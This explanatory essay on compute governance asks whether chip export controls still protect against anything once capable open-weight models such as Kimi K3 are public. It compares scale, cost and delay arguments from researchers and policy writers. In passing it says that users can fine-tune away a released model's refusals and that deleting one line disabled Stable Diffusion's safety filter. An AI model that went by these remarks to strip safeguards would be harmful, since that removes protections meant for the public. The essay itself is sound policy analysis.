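# Whether chip controls still protect against anything once capable AI model weights are public

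## What chip controls do, and what publishing a model's weights changes

Chip controls are rules that limit who may buy, hold or rent the specialised processors used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best-known example is the export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022 and revised a year later, which barred companies from selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI. The reasoning is that training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at a given time, takes thousands of these chips, so an organisation that cannot get them cannot train one.

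Some developers, however, publish their finished models. Anyone can then download a copy, and running it takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it. A control designed around training may therefore do little to restrict someone who starts with a finished model. Its effect depends on what that person wants to do with the model and how many chips that takes.

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Text enters the model as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and a program predicts the next token by multiplying and adding with the weights. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds in trillions of tokens and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Inference means running the trained model to produce output, which doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning is further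 training of an existing model on a comparatively small amount of data, for instance to make it better at legal drafting or to remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities, and it doesn't necessarily require access to the older model's weights. "Compute" means both the computing work, which researchers count in single arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the chips that do it.

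### Why governments settled on chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute, and people who know how to combine them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is the ingredient a government could most realistically govern, because it has four properties that the others mostly lack.

Large-scale compute is detectable. A training cluster holds tens of thousands of chips and draws tens of megawatts. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips announced by Amazon would consume more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and storage. Buildings that can supply this much power cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and grid connections. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class, above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. Such data centres are hard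 to hide, although some could sit underground or inside other industrial sites. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models run in it.

Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one person's calculation cannot do another's at the same time. Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. There is no comparable measure of a research team's talent. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, so a rule applied to three or four companies covers nearly the whole supply. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build.

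Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties. None of the other ingredients gets a "high" on any of them.

Sastry and colleagues give another reason to control chips. Most product regulation deals with use, but they argue that this would not be enough for AI. A single copy of a model runs on relatively little compute, so regulators would struggle to find all the places where people run it. Some harms may also be out of proportion to the scale of use. For example, a pathogen design can spread much further than the model that produced it. They therefore prefer to step in "upstream", while somebody is still gathering the chips to build the model. The argument is good as long as the model has yet to be built, but once a capable model is on the internet, other people can use it without building their own.

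### What changes when the weights are public

Sastry and colleagues also rate the output of the process, the trained model, as "low" for detectability, "medium" for excludability, "low" for quantifiability and "high" for supply chain concentration. Those ratings describe trained models in general, including the ones that companies keep on their own guarded servers. Public models (also called open-weight models) are harder to control.

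A company that keeps its model's weights private can control who uses the model and how, by refusing customers, closing accounts and filtering requests. It loses that control when it publishes the weights. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that users can get around the developer's safeguards, that anyone with the skill and computing resources can fine-tune the model without oversight, and that release is irreversible. The developer can issue a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and people with bad intentions have good reason not to. Deleting the original file doesn't remove the copies others have made. There is a precedent in cryptography, where the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm (Sastry and colleagues).

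A published weights file is hard to detect because it draws no power and needs no building. Kimi K3, a Chinese public model, has 2.8 trillion weights stored at about four bits each. The file is roughly 1.5 terabytes and fits on a hard drive that one person can carry. Running the model takes power and chips, but a small installation looks like any other rack of servers.

Quantifiability is a little less clear-cut. The file's exact size is public, but a regulator would want to know how many copies exist, who has them and what each can do after its owner has modified it, and there is no ready measure of these.

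Few organisations can make capable models, and this remains true after one model's weights are published. That concentration helps only before publication. Once a single developer in one jurisdiction releases the weights, the number of other possible suppliers makes no difference to the people who already have the file.

Public models were a minor worry when they lagged far behind private ones, but that changed in about three years. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers it approved case by case. The following month, CyberScoop reported, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. Meta released the next version, Llama 2, openly that July. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before answering. Its ability surprised observers, as Webster (2026)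 recalls in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a model with one trillion parameters in July 2025, described in *Kimi K2* (2025), and Kimi K3 in July 2026. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot conceded that the new model still trailed the two strongest private models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 was close to the strongest private models on some kinds of work and further behind on others. On a test of graduate-level science questions it scored 93.5%, against 92.6% and 94.1% for the two private models. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed a multi-step cyber attack scenario once in ten attempts, while the strongest private models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, succeeded six or seven times.

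### How much less compute a finished model needs

Training a model takes about three times as much computation per token as running it, by a rule of thumb that researchers still use from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). When a model processes one token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so inference takes about 2 FLOP per weight. Training requires the same forward pass and then a backward pass, which computes how each weight contributed to the error and takes about 4 FLOP per weight, for a total of about 6 FLOP per weight for every training token.

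In many large models only some of the weights do any work on a given token. These models, which go by the name "mixture of experts", contain many parallel blocks of weights and a router that picks a few of them each time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of Mixtral, a model with 47 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for any one token. Its computing cost is that of a 13-billion-parameter model, although all 47 billion have to sit in memory. For such models the number that belongs in the formulas is the active parameters, a substitution that *Hugging Carbon* (2026) makes when estimating what published models cost to train. So:

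Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) combines the formulas for training compute and running compute in one equation, counting the tokens a model reads and writes. The number of parameters cancels out when one formula is divided by the other, so a model of any size must process about three times as many tokens as it was trained on before running it has used as much compute as training it.

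Suppose a developer trained a model with 104 billion active parameters, the figure in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, on 30 trillion tokens. The token count is an assumption, but a realistic one, since DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens. Suppose also that somebody downloads the model and uses it for a job of 100 million tokens, which is about 75 million words, or several hundred long books.

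| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion | 1.87 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Processing one token | 2 × 104 billion | 2.08 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| The 100-million-token job | 2.08 × 10¹¹ × 100 million | 2.08 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| The job as a share of training | 2.08 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 1.87 × 10²⁵ | about one millionth |
| Tokens at which running equals training | 3 × 30 trillion | 90 trillion |

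An Nvidia H800, a data-centre accelerator (a chip built for AI work), performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, one chip would take about six hours to do the job and about 600 years to do the training. Real training runs get much less out of their chips; Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumes between 15% and 35% of the maximum. At those rates, 10,000 chips would need two to five months for the training. One chip could not do the job in practice because it could not hold the model, and Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators for serving it. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million tokens of output, so a customer would pay $1,500 for the job even if all 100 million tokens were output.

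The training run in the example is also modest. The largest run in Epoch AI's published figures, which trained Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 27 times as much.

The formulas leave out several things, including attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues dropped it because they worked with short texts, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) confirms that the computation per token is about two operations per parameter only when the model is large or the text short. Kimi K3 accepts up to a million tokens at once. Only 24 of its 93 layers use the kind of attention that needs more computation as the text grows, but at full length the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, applied roughly to those layers, gives somewhat more computation for attention than for all the active parameters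 together. A job that consists of very long texts could therefore take two or three times the computation shown in the table, or a few millionths of the training computation instead of one millionth.

Reinforcement learning has the opposite effect. After the main training phase, developers have the model attempt many tasks and adjust its weights to favour the attempts that score well. Each attempt requires inference, often a lot of it. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach only 5% to 20% of their maximum speed during this phase. Because the training formula leaves out this inference, training took more than 1.87 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the job's share of the total is lower.

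An estimate of the job's size should also count reasoning tokens. Models such as Kimi K3 write long passages of reasoning before they answer, so a user may pay for many times more text than the answer contains.

Developers have a commercial reason to widen the gap further. For a given training budget, about 20 training tokens per parameter is the most efficient ratio. Sardana and colleagues show that a developer who expects heavy use does better to train a smaller model for longer, because the compute saved on inference outweighs the extra training. In one of their cases, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process two trillion tokens over its lifetime. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data instead saves 17% of the total compute. The model in the worked example has almost 290 training tokens per active parameter. If the developer then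 publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them can run the model with less compute, but only the developer needs the chips for the longer training.

Although each use of a model takes very little computing power, inference can still take a lot in total because a popular model is used so many times. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud division that 90% of its machine-learning workload was inference.

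### When a control binds, and on whom

A chip control binds on an activity if lifting the control would let the actor do more of that activity. Controls do not bind for a person who needs a few dozen chips for a few hours and can rent them from a cloud company that does not vet its customers, because lifting every control would change nothing for that person. They do bind for a company that has customers waiting and cannot buy the chips to serve them. Webster describes Chinese AI start-ups in roughly this position, with too few chips to meet demand and train their next models at the same time.

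A chip control may limit an actor by making chips so scarce and expensive that the actor buys fewer. But if the actor first runs short of something else, such as money, electricity or skill, the control has no effect on them even though chips are scarce. A control that does limit someone may still not protect anybody, because it may delay a hospital's translation service without hindering a fraudster.

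The effect of chip controls after release therefore has to be assessed separately for each activity. Five activities matter, and they need enormously different amounts of compute.

1. Running a model. One person or a small team puts the model to work on a task of their own. The worked example belongs here.
2. Adapting it. By the training formula, fine-tuning all the active parameters of the same model on 100 million tokens would take three times the compute of the job in the table, or about three millionths of the original training. Distilling the model into a smaller one, or extending its abilities with more training, can take far more.
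3. Training a successor. Public weights save a competitor some of the work, but a new frontier model still needs a full training run, and the standard keeps rising. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.
4. Serving millions of users. If ten million people each use 10,000 tokens a day, the model in the example reaches 90 trillion tokens, and so matches the cost of its training, in about two and a half years. At 100,000 tokens a day, which is plausible for people who use it to write software, it takes three months.
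5. Running large numbers of agents, that is, copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. The totals can match those of a mass-market service, but a single organisation directs all the work. About 900,000 jobs of 100 million tokens each would equal the training run.

The licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone run, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model free of charge, so legal permission hardly differs between these activities, and a criminal would ignore any restrictions anyway. Moonshot AI asks for a separate agreement only from businesses that sell access to models and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. It also asks for a visible credit in the largest commercial products.

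The effect of chip controls also depends on the actor. An individual may have a gaming computer and a credit card. A criminal group has more money and may use stolen accounts or break into other people's servers, though the owners can shut it out once they notice. A company can raise far larger sums, but it buys its chips openly, signs contracts and has something to lose in court. A state can subsidise its own chip industry, buy through intermediaries and wait. The American export controls were aimed from the start at states and the companies based in them, rather than at individuals. The same rule can therefore tightly restrict a Chinese company that wants to serve ten million customers but have no effect on a criminal in the same city who wants to run one copy of that company's model.

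## The case that chip controls stop protecting once weights are public

Critics of chip controls treat a criminal who wants to run one copy of a public model as the typical case. Their argument has four steps.

1. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.
2. Running or adapting a copy takes little compute.
3. So many people and companies have that much compute that no government can police it.
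4. Chip controls therefore no longer matter for any harm the released model can do.

Hardly anyone disputes that copies of public weights can't be recalled. Seger and colleagues expected leaks like LLaMA's to be frequent, so developers who never meant to publish their weights may also be unable to recall them.

They were also early to work out how cheap small-scale use is. In 2023 they estimated that training the largest version of Llama 2 had cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while running it on a 750-word prompt cost between 0.2 and 6 cents. Even at the lowest training cost and the highest running cost, the money spent on training would pay for about 28 million prompts. The model fitted on two data-centre chips, which anyone could rent for about $4 an hour. Some changes to a model take almost no effort. For example, deleting one line of code switched off the safety filter of the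 image generator Stable Diffusion. They note that giving a model a dangerous skill it lacks is harder, because it takes a suitable dataset and some expertise as well as chips.

Critics often compare AI with nuclear weapons to show that nobody can police so little compute. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) observe that nuclear non-proliferation has been somewhat enforceable, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent, though AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* names compute as the closest thing to one. The comparison is reasonable for a cluster of tens of thousands of chips, but not for two rented chips, which look like any other customer's.

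Once weights are public, chip controls do not protect against harms that need no more compute than an attacker could get despite the controls. Seger and colleagues suggest that somebody trying to disrupt critical infrastructure may need to find only one serious vulnerability, and that a few runs of the model might be enough. They call this conceivable but do not point to a case where it happened. They also concede that running a model at very large scale takes a lot of compute, and that relatively few people have the skill and the chips to run and modify highly capable models. The words "any harm" in the last step of the argument are therefore too strong, unless every serious harm turns out to need only a little compute. Seger and colleagues did expect more people to gain the necessary skill and chips. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and, in theory, about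 $450,000 by September 2022.

### A narrow claim and a broad one

Some people conclude from this argument only that chip controls give no protection against the misuse of a model that is already public, while others conclude that chip controls are obsolete. The first conclusion does not imply the second, because controls that do nothing about Kimi K3 might still delay the training of a stronger model that is not yet public.

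Kapoor and Narayanan make a slightly softer version of the narrow claim. They call US chip controls a "modest intervention" on which reasonable people can disagree, but judge them "far less effective" at keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. They estimate that the general public is at most a few months behind the frontier, because of public models and the online access that leading developers sell.

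Fewer people hold the broad claim than the tone of the debate suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor came nearest to it a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also for the Knight Institute. It counts hardware export controls among the "nonproliferation" policies, which try to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, and calls such policies infeasible to enforce because the know-how is already widespread, better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the barrier, and even the cost of training a leading model is insignificant for a state. The point about cost does not really answer the case for chip controls, since a government with plenty of money may still find that nobody is allowed to sell it the chips.

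*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that the scale of a model's main training phase no longer determines how capable it is, a premise that would support the broad claim. Grogan's best example is GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with less compute in that phase than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Much of the improvement came from later training. But later training also runs on chips, and so does the long reasoning at the time of use that Grogan names as another substitute. The example supports the view that compute has moved to other stages, where a developer could also be short of chips.

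Most critics writing in 2026 take the middle position that chip controls can slow a rival but cannot settle who leads in AI. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, from August 2026, takes this view. Chinese companies kept releasing better public models despite the controls, and engineers everywhere now adapt them. Over the preceding year, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and developers had built more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. The article argues that restricting a few suppliers will not secure the lead when improvements come from so many places. It grants that downloads are not the same as products or revenue, and it denies outright that any of this makes export controls obsolete, since they still impose "meaningful costs and delays" in areas such as chipmaking equipment.

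Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) puts more weight on efficiency. Developers can get more out of the same chips by improving algorithms, model designs and how they run finished models, and DeepSeek released a highly competitive public model that way. The article adds that smugglers undermine the rules, and that countries now also compete over how quickly their businesses adopt AI. It concludes that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, although export controls "will remain a key tool". It proposes adding limits on training compute, checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud, and restrictions on what queries they can run. Much of this still controls compute, and the query restrictions would not affect someone running a downloaded copy.

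Chip controls may also encourage the countries they target to develop substitutes. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025), China responded to losing the best American hardware by trying to build the whole chain of AI technology itself. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) notes that people who used to argue about whether chip controls could contain Chinese AI now argue about how long the controls can delay it.

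An episode in June 2026 gave critics of chip controls an example, though it involved a control on models rather than chips. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The next day, as Lawfare recounts, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets any business download and run it. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, and the timing is not evidence that GLM-5.2 could do everything the withdrawn models could. But customers who had lost access could now download an alternative that the US government could not withdraw.

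### Why cheaper models might catch up

Better algorithms also help the developer with a hundred times as many chips, so efficiency alone does not explain why anyone would catch up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that each further increase in compute improves a model less, and that developers with small budgets will therefore approach the performance of the best-funded ones.

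Their model, developed at MIT, compares a frontier developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on every new model. Each year, for both developers, hardware delivers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make that computation 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year (1.4 × 2.8), and the frontier developer's about 14-fold.

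The measure of performance is loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. For training compute C, the model assumes:

Loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

No amount of compute removes the 1.7. The rest shrinks slowly, and halving it takes nearly 90 times as much compute. Subtracting the frontier developer's loss from the meek developer's gives the gap after t years:

Gap = 1070 × [(3.9^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

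C₀ is the starting compute, about 10²⁰ operations for $1,000. Year 0 is 2017, when by the paper's reckoning a training budget of $1,000 was still state of the art. The formula then gives these values:

| Years since the start | Frontier developer's spending on one model | Meek developer's spending | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 (the peak) |
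| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | $1,000 | 0.01 |

The extra spending widens the lead for about three years. The lead then starts to shrink, because both developers are getting close to 1.7 and the frontier developer has less left to gain. The last row is not a forecast, since $110 trillion is roughly the world's annual economic output. However, Gundlach and colleagues find that the gap hardly changes if spending growth slows or stops after five years. The timing of the peak is more sensitive to the exponent that describes how loss falls with compute. With an older estimate of that exponent, the lead peaks after about ten years.

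People who only want to run a model catch up faster still. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of the model a user can run at a given price grows ninefold a year. Under their assumptions, a model ten times as large corresponds to a hundred times as much training compute, so the training compute behind the models a user can run grows even faster, until they can run the best model there is. This requires that someone has trained that model and lets others run it, as a developer does by publishing the weights.

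The data are sparse. Commercial models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens came very close to the best ones on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared models by number of parameters, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap appeared to be constant or even growing.

The result also depends on the assumption that models learn from a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain about models that learn from their own attempts at tasks or from text that other models have written. This reservation is serious because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

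Another assumption is that both developers benefit equally from progress, whereas chip controls exist to keep some developers from benefiting. As a rough test, if hardware stops improving for the meek developer but algorithms keep improving, the formula gives a gap of 0.16 after ten years instead of 0.09, and the gap takes about 14 years to fall to 0.09. In this model, a complete hardware freeze would delay the meek developer by about four years but not prevent convergence. Secrecy about algorithms could slow the meek developer further.

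The main objection, raised in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), concerns what loss leaves out. All three of the earlier paper's authors also worked on this one. The 2026 paper proves that the gap eventually vanishes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions a model gets right. On a measure without an upper limit, the gap usually remains. Under mild conditions, it vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

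The same skill can fall on either side, depending on how one measures it. Suppose a model works through a task one step at a time, any mistake ruins the task, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, while one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693 steps. A user who checks every step would barely notice the difference, but a user who hands over whole projects could give the second model tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

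Fogelson and colleagues conclude that compute controls act as "a delay rather than a permanent ceiling" for abilities with an upper limit. Controls can sustain a lasting gap in abilities that have no such limit. Dangerous abilities include both kinds. Guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon mostly requires crossing a threshold, and once cheap models have crossed it, a better model adds little. There may be no limit to the number of targets an attacker can hit, or to how well the attack adapts to active defenders. The Meek Models result therefore supports the broad claim only for threshold abilities, and only in the long run, because the gap widens before it narrows. The result isn't needed for a model that is already public, because everyone who downloads it has the ability at once.

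Gundlach and colleagues claim only that restricting compute "may not suffice" to keep frontier capabilities from spreading, and suggest that governments might also have to regulate data, algorithms and new research. They add that in the years when large developers are still ahead, trusted organisations can study powerful models and design safety procedures before everyone has those models.

### Defences instead of denial

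Many critics of chip controls would rather put the effort into defence. In *You Can't Export-Control the Future*, the International Center for Law & Economics describes AI as "less like uranium and more like malware", hard to contain and easy to adapt. It wants policy to focus on where people use models, such as cloud services, identity checks and monitoring tools, and to encourage the spread of open-source tools for defenders. As with Chatham House's proposal, cloud checks miss anyone who runs a model on their own machines, but better-protected targets are harder to attack wherever the model runs.

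Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to deal with harm. Resilience policies include early-warning systems, incentives for software companies to use AI in defence, more technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. These policies also cover institutions that have little to do with AI, such as a free press. The two also cautiously favour open model releases so that defenders have good tools, and so they directly disagree with anyone who wants to keep capable models scarce.

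Denial depends on a single barrier, which is one reason to prefer resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, the barrier fails everywhere at once, and the damage is greater if nobody has prepared other defences. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, by contrast, works whether an attacker has a public model, a stolen one or none at all. To make denial work, governments would also have to go far beyond chip controls and restrict public models and even paid access to capable ones. Kapoor and Narayanan believe this would give the state lasting power over what people may build and publish.

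Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders used the same tools, often with better access to the systems being tested, and software became safer as a result. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet went through a bad period when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. They also doubt that the US federal government, which would have to fund and coordinate much of the effort, is good at this kind of work.

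These admissions strengthen the case for delay. If hospitals need two years to secure their systems, a policy that delays a dangerous public model by six months is worth having, even though it protects nobody from models that are already public. Kapoor and Narayanan accept something close to this when they write that early testing of new models could give defenders more time to prepare, but they object to making denial the main defence.

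They have kept to that view as models have improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep growing quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They want a broad mix of defences and call resilience the most neglected part.

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, and that open releases might make one harder to control. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, so they give this possibility little weight in their recommendations. Anyone who expects such a system soon would have to give it much more.

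## The case that chip controls still limit scale and buy time

Defenders of chip controls mostly concede that the controls cannot stop one person from running one copy of a public model. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek published R1, Heim and Huang wrote in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* that controls have "less impact" on single-user applications. They expected a larger effect on uses that require running a model at great scale, such as mass surveillance. If they are right, critics who cite a criminal with a downloaded model are relying on the case that chip controls were always least likely to affect. The controls could still hold back someone who wants a million copies of the model, very long reasoning on every task, or a better model than any that is public.

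### How many copies an actor can run

Lennart Heim, then a compute researcher at the RAND research institute, makes the argument from quantity most fully in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He compares chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but will struggle to supply a large market or develop several products at once. Similarly, a country with few chips can concentrate enough of them in one training run to produce a competitive model, since even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. It then has fewer chips left for running the model, experiments and rival developers.

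Heim therefore expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, and did not count this against the controls. He preferred to measure the lead by how many "virtual employees" (AI systems doing office work) each economy could run. He put the American advantage at roughly ten to one, although a chart in the same commentary shows the United States with 77% of computing capacity and China with 12%, which is closer to six to one.

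The comparison is easy to calculate for a public model because everyone has the same file. The model in the earlier example has 104 billion active parameters. If a chip running it delivers a tenth of its maximum of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the chip processes about 480 tokens a second, or 42 million a day.

| Chips available | Tokens per day | Jobs of 100 million tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.7 billion | 27 |
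| 100,000 | 4.2 trillion | 42,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 42 trillion | 415,000 |

A control that left a state with 100,000 chips instead of a million would cut the number of agents it could run by nine-tenths, but the group with 64 chips would still finish its 27 jobs a day.

Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies typically spend 60–80% of their compute on running models for users, and did even before reasoning models made answers longer. A chip shortage would mostly affect this use. In the ChinaTalk interview *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim describes a developer that can serve one million people instead of ten million. It collects less user data and earns less, so it can buy fewer chips for its next model. He admits that a government could break this cycle by paying for the chips.

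Fewer chips also mean fewer experiments. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Heim liken AI development to chemistry, where a laboratory discards many failed mixtures before one works. In answer to the claim that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more inventive, they argue that if less compute led to better ideas, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. Even if they are right, a developer can publish a capable model without leading the field. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, still released GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

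In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the controls were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. Purchases of that size can be hidden, but purchases of $10 billion or $100 billion are much harder to hide. Amodei expected AI that outperforms almost all people at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that China's ability to get millions of chips would determine whether one bloc or two had what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so it has a commercial interest in the policy.

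Amodei was thinking of who could build such a system, but his distinction would also matter if the weights were published. Anyone with a suitable set of chips could then run one of the geniuses, but running a whole country of them would still take a data centre.

The quantity argument would fail if millions of chips got past the controls. According to Heim, this has already happened once, when TSMC made about three million chip dies for the Chinese company Huawei, which ordered them through a front company. Together they provide about as much computing power as a million H100s. Legal substitutes would have the same effect if Chinese factories could make enough of them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis that suggests this is a long way off, with Huawei producing 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

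The argument would also fail if a shortage of something other than chips limited buyers first. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, said in the ChinaTalk interview that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States, which suggested that either there was no shortage of chips or few customers wanted them.

Falling costs weaken the argument for some uses but not others. However cheap computing becomes, ten times the chips will run ten times the agents, so the advantage lasts where the outcome depends on who can run more agents, as between two armies or between an attacker and a defender. But in mass surveillance, the case Heim and Huang chose, reading every message a population sends takes a roughly fixed number of tokens. If the cost per token keeps falling, a government with few chips will eventually manage it, so a shortage of chips probably delays the harm rather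 than preventing it.

### When each answer takes more computing

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considers what happens if running a model becomes more expensive. Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pre-training, the first phase of training. OpenAI's o1 then showed that a model also does better when it reasons for longer before answering. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord argues that if future gains come mostly from longer reasoning, both stolen and public weights lose value, because whoever holds them must pay for the reasoning each time they use the model.

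Ord's example holds training at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while the compute used for each task grows a hundredfold. Someone who steals or downloads the weights avoids the cost of one GPT-4-level training run but must still pay the higher cost of running the model. The saving also shrinks by about a factor of four each year because chips and algorithms improve, so after three years it is worth about a sixty-fourth as much.

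His rough figures for such a model are 10¹² parameters, 10¹³ training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. Applying the formulas for training and running gives:

Training = 6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

One short answer = 2 × 10¹² × 1,000 = 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

One long answer = 2 × 10¹² × 100,000 = 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Generating 30 billion short answers, or 300 million long ones, takes as much compute as training the model did. (Ord leaves out the factors 6 and 2, so his break-even point for short answers is 10 billion.) Suppose a chip delivers 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the price Seger and colleagues used in 2023. A short answer then takes one chip 20 seconds and costs about a cent, while a long one takes 33 minutes and costs $1.11.

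| Answers needed | Cost with short answers | Cost with long answers | Share of all compute that free weights save: short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $11 | $1,100 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 million | $11,000 | $1.1 million | over 99.99% | 99.7% |
| 10 billion | $110 million | $11 billion | 75% | 3% |

Ord's conclusion is right for the last row. A company that wants to serve the public gains little from free weights if it then needs $11 billion of computing. But somebody who needs a thousand answers pays $1,100 and still avoids nearly all the cost of building the model. Ord acknowledges that a person with a single question could let the model generate trillions of tokens before the total cost changed much. His argument therefore strengthens the quantity argument but does little to show that chip controls prevent small-scale misuse. Using more compute per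 answer also reduces the number of copies a developer can run on the day a model is finished. If each copy uses a hundred times the compute, the same chips can handle 1% as many tasks.

More chips can also produce better answers, as well as more of them, by letting a model reason for longer. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference compute does about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training compute (10^0.7), so a hundredfold increase does about as much as a 25-fold increase (10^1.4). Two people with the same public weights could therefore get quite different abilities from them, and a chip control would limit how capable the model is for the users it restricts.

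The downside is that a rich attacker could use 100,000 times the usual compute on a few important tasks and bring a public model up to a level that nobody saw in testing. But Ord notes that many methods stop helping after a while, and MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also finds diminishing returns and then a plateau.

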